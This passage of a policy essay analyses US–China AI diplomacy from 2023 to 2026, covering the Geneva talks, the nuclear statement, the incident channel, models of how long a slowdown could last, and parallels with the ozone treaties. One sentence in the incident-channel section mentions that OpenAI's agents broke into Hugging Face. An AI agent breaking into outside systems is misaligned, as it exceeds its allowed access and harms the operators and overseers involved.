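Selective enforcement is one reason for doubt. Chinese regulators often enforce rules through campaigns, and the 2026 clean-up dealt with over six times as many AI products as were on the national and local lists combined. Many were probably small apps or repeat offenders, but the total still suggests that a lot of products operate outside the rules until a campaign begins. The measures also let officials decide which violations are serious, so a ministry that wanted Chinese models to succeed could find few serious violations among the leading developers.

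*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a treaty proposal that relies on independent national regulators with the power to shut down training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. The essay objects that China's political system does not aim for regulatory independence. A limit could still be enforceable, because an order from the leadership can be more effective than an independent agency, but it would last only as long as the leadership wanted it.

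Local governments have an interest in promoting AI. Shanghai subsidizes companies that rent computing power to develop large models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Beijing has over 200 registered models, 30% of the national total, according to the municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Officials who advertise the number of models in their city are unlikely to volunteer that one of them is too large. Shandong's officials knew about illegal CFC-11 two years before the national campaign, and the foam industry was worth much less to them than AI is to Shanghai.

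The state also uses AI itself. The measures cover only services to the public, so a ministry, a police force or the army can use an unregistered model. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. His ministry might want Chinese models that could find the same weaknesses first. Regulators who enforced a cap on Alibaba or Moonshot might still have no authority over a training run for the army, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome.

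## US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

Foreign inspectors could check a Chinese training run only with Beijing's consent, so any common limit on AI has to start with negotiations. The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since 2024. They have discussed its risks and agreed to warn each other of incidents, but neither is known to have proposed a limit on what companies may build.

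### The first talks and the nuclear statement

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but took on no obligations. Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI.

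Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reproduced the Chinese account. Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official, led the Chinese side, and officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American side. The Chinese delegation included the internet regulator, which registers AI services, and the planning agency that is now preparing the AI law. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules. Most of the agencies that would have to carry out a bargain over chips and limits therefore attended.

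At the meeting, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or framework of rules, although both sides called it constructive.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this statement and the Chinese government repeated it in its own summary, so there is little doubt that both leaders accepted it. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision and neither can check how the other's command system works. No second round of the Geneva talks is known to have taken place before Biden left office in January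 2025.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The talks resumed under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

This time trade negotiators lead the AI dialogue. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade talks, held its first session during trade consultations between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue could therefore suffer if the trade talks go badly, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

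Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Each announces a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, while the Chinese text uses AI.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, and his officials now use it too. An American document about "super intelligence" may therefore not be about AI that surpasses human abilities, which is what most researchers mean by "superintelligence". The White House says both leaders agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials have kept saying "AI" in their own statements.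 The two governments can agree to talk without settling on a definition, but a treaty would need one.

The White House did not explain what would count as an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. It is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). For example, nobody outside the talks knows whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

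Even a well-defined channel would depend on governments reporting their own failures. It seems most useful for AI incidents that spread across borders, because these would be hard to hide and both governments would want help stopping them.

Bessent has been more specific about the dialogue than either text. He suggested it could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both are sensible starting points, because neither government gains when a terrorist group gets a more capable model. In November Bessent said the exchange included testing models before release and warning each other of incidents, but no commitment to slow down.

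The next session was due in November. It is unclear whether it took place.

### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders.

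The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had reached a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA notes that neither government included this agreement in a written statement after the talks.

Trump made a different announcement to reporters the same day, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He worried that AI "may be too super" and said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would restrict or when the two governments would negotiate them.

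The table separates the points that both governments have put in writing from those that rest on one side's word.

| Date | Point | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written | Written |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written | Written |
| September 2026 | Channel for incidents | Written | Written |
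| September 2026 | Both leaders will say "super intelligence" | Written | Text uses "AI" |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent, on television | Only Xi's general call for human control |
| November 2026 | Exchange on testing before release | Bessent | Only "risks and benefits" in the September text |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump, to reporters | Not in the official account |

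Bessent may well be right about the military agreement, since it is close to what both governments put in writing about nuclear weapons in 2024. Beijing may have left it out because the conversation was vaguer than he implied, or because it did not want to bind its armed forces in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries.

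Liao warns that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. The wording would allow this, because an officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would still be "involved".

### Washington's and Beijing's positions on limits

The Trump administration will talk to China about AI but rejects rules that could end the US lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The US also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Days before he announced the joint guardrails, Trump told the Shenzhen economic summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

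These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Trump objects to international bodies with authority over American companies, and an arrangement between two presidents would not create one. Such an arrangement could also cover most of the industry, since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. But an enforceable limit would need someone to check compliance, and Trump could object to any inspector with access to American data centres for the same reason.

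The administration faces some domestic pressure. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of AI far more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. The Democrats gained ground in the midterm elections that month, but the president, who vows not to "stifle" AI, could veto such a bill.

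China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The text that China (2025) submitted to a UN commission gives equal weight to development and security. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for countries to test and assess its risks. It also states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions to hold others back.

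This leaves little room for a slowdown led by Washington. A cap on the size of training runs that applied equally to everyone might be compatible with the initiative, but a pause that froze Chinese companies about six months behind American ones would not be, especially while export controls remained in force. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi did not repeat this, but his own phrase, to "develop and manage AI for good", puts development first.

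China also wants a different forum. In July 2025 it published an action plan and proposed an international AI cooperation organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Its foreign ministry says the United Nations should have the central role. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing countries, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington would probably regard an organization in Shanghai, or a UN body with real powers, as the global governance Kratsios rejects. For now, both governments can accept the bilateral dialogue.

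Each side attributes the talks to its own strength. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading, and that the US would take its practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese state media and commentators say Washington wanted talks because it feared China was getting ahead. Neither explanation helps much in negotiating a limit, because a government that believes its strength made the other side willing to talk has little reason to give up any of it.

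### How long a slowdown could last

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible.

The argument can be put as a simple formula. Let $L$ be the American lead in months and $M$ the smallest lead Washington is willing to accept. Let $a$ and $c$ be the pace of American and Chinese progress, with 1 as the normal rate. A slowdown can then last for:

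$$t = \frac{L - M}{c - a}$$

With a six-month lead and no minimum, American developers could work at half speed for $6 / (1 - 0.5) = 12$ months, or stop completely for six. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, they would slow down as well. At a Chinese pace of 0.8, half speed in America could last 20 months. Amodei's preferred policies, tighter export controls and stronger defences against distillation, would raise the lead $L$ and lower the Chinese pace $c$.

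Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, objects that nobody has specified $M$, the required lead. When she asked in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody gave her a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If the required lead grows whenever the actual lead does, $L - M$ stays at zero and the slowdown never begins.

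She thinks the cause is largely psychological. Benchmarks have consistently shown Chinese models behind, but people in Washington point to other Chinese advantages, and she argues that most of these are weaker than they seem:

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
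- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese platforms rarely share data with one another, so developers in both countries pretrain on much the same material.

Her case is strongest for a slowdown of a few months, during which none of these factors could change much. Over several years, China could build more chip factories, which would make its electricity more useful. Washington also has a good reason to want some margin, because estimates of the gap differ by several months and a developer could keep its best model secret. That justifies a minimum margin of perhaps a few months, but not one that keeps rising. Amodei's rule can't guide policy until somebody chooses a number.

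The formula also shows why Chinese agreement would be so valuable. If both countries slowed to the same pace, $c - a$ would be zero and the American lead would never run out. The United States could then slow down for as long as China did, provided it could tell whether China was complying.

### Chinese scientists and developers

Some Chinese scientists have supported slowing down. The most outspoken is probably Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected his and other Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Because of that aim, the collection is useful for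 finding people in China who share MIRI's worries, but not for judging how common those worries are.

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University, and Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, signed the proposal. Unlike a pause, a red line restricts only particular abilities, so a country that is behind can accept it and still try to catch up.

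Of the Chinese developers, Zhipu has come closest to promising a pause. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalize a company that ignores them.

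The leading Chinese developers show little sign of wanting the whole industry to slow down. The heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek have both made human-level or superhuman AI their goal. Because their companies are behind American developers, they could gain from a pause that applied only to the Americans, but would lose their chance to catch up if it applied to everyone.

Chinese scientists may still matter, even if they don't decide what Beijing would accept. Tang Xiaoyan's research drew the government's attention to ozone in the 1980s, and Yi Zeng and his colleagues could similarly get loss of control of AI onto the agenda.

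### Comparison with 1989–1990

In 1989 China could study the text of the Montreal Protocol, estimate the costs and ask for changes before it joined. AI negotiators have no such text, so China cannot estimate what joining an AI agreement would cost.

American and European CFC producers had also committed to cuts first, whether or not China joined the Montreal Protocol, and the US government had been among the treaty's strongest supporters. The head of one leading American AI developer has asked for slower development, as DuPont once supported a cap on CFCs, but the US government refuses binding limits on AI.

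This changes the participation condition. In 1990 other countries' cuts dropped out of China's calculation because China would benefit from them either way. American developers would probably accept a strict limit only if Chinese developers did too, so their restraint becomes something Beijing can obtain only by joining. If it is worth $R$ to Beijing, the condition becomes:

$$P + T + B + R \geq C + S$$

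Washington faces the same kind of condition, with Chinese restraint as its $R$. Both governments could therefore gain from an agreement without payment if each valued the other's restraint more than its own freedom to race. Their public statements suggest that neither currently does. Either government would also place little value on $R$ if it expected the other to cheat.

In the 1990 CFC talks, China bargained alongside India and the Group of 77 for money from richer governments. It is now signing up developing countries for its own AI partnerships. If the United States ever wanted a worldwide limit on AI, it might have to negotiate with China over those countries' terms as well as China's own.

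The US–China talks on AI may resemble the ozone talks of 1985 more than those of 1989. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to exchanging information on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. But the negotiators had already argued over rival proposals for controlling CFCs, and they agreed to keep working on a protocol, which became the Montreal Protocol two years later. The American and Chinese governments have not published a draft limit on AI or agreed to write one.

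Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they are serious about joint guardrails, they could begin by publishing a text both governments have approved.
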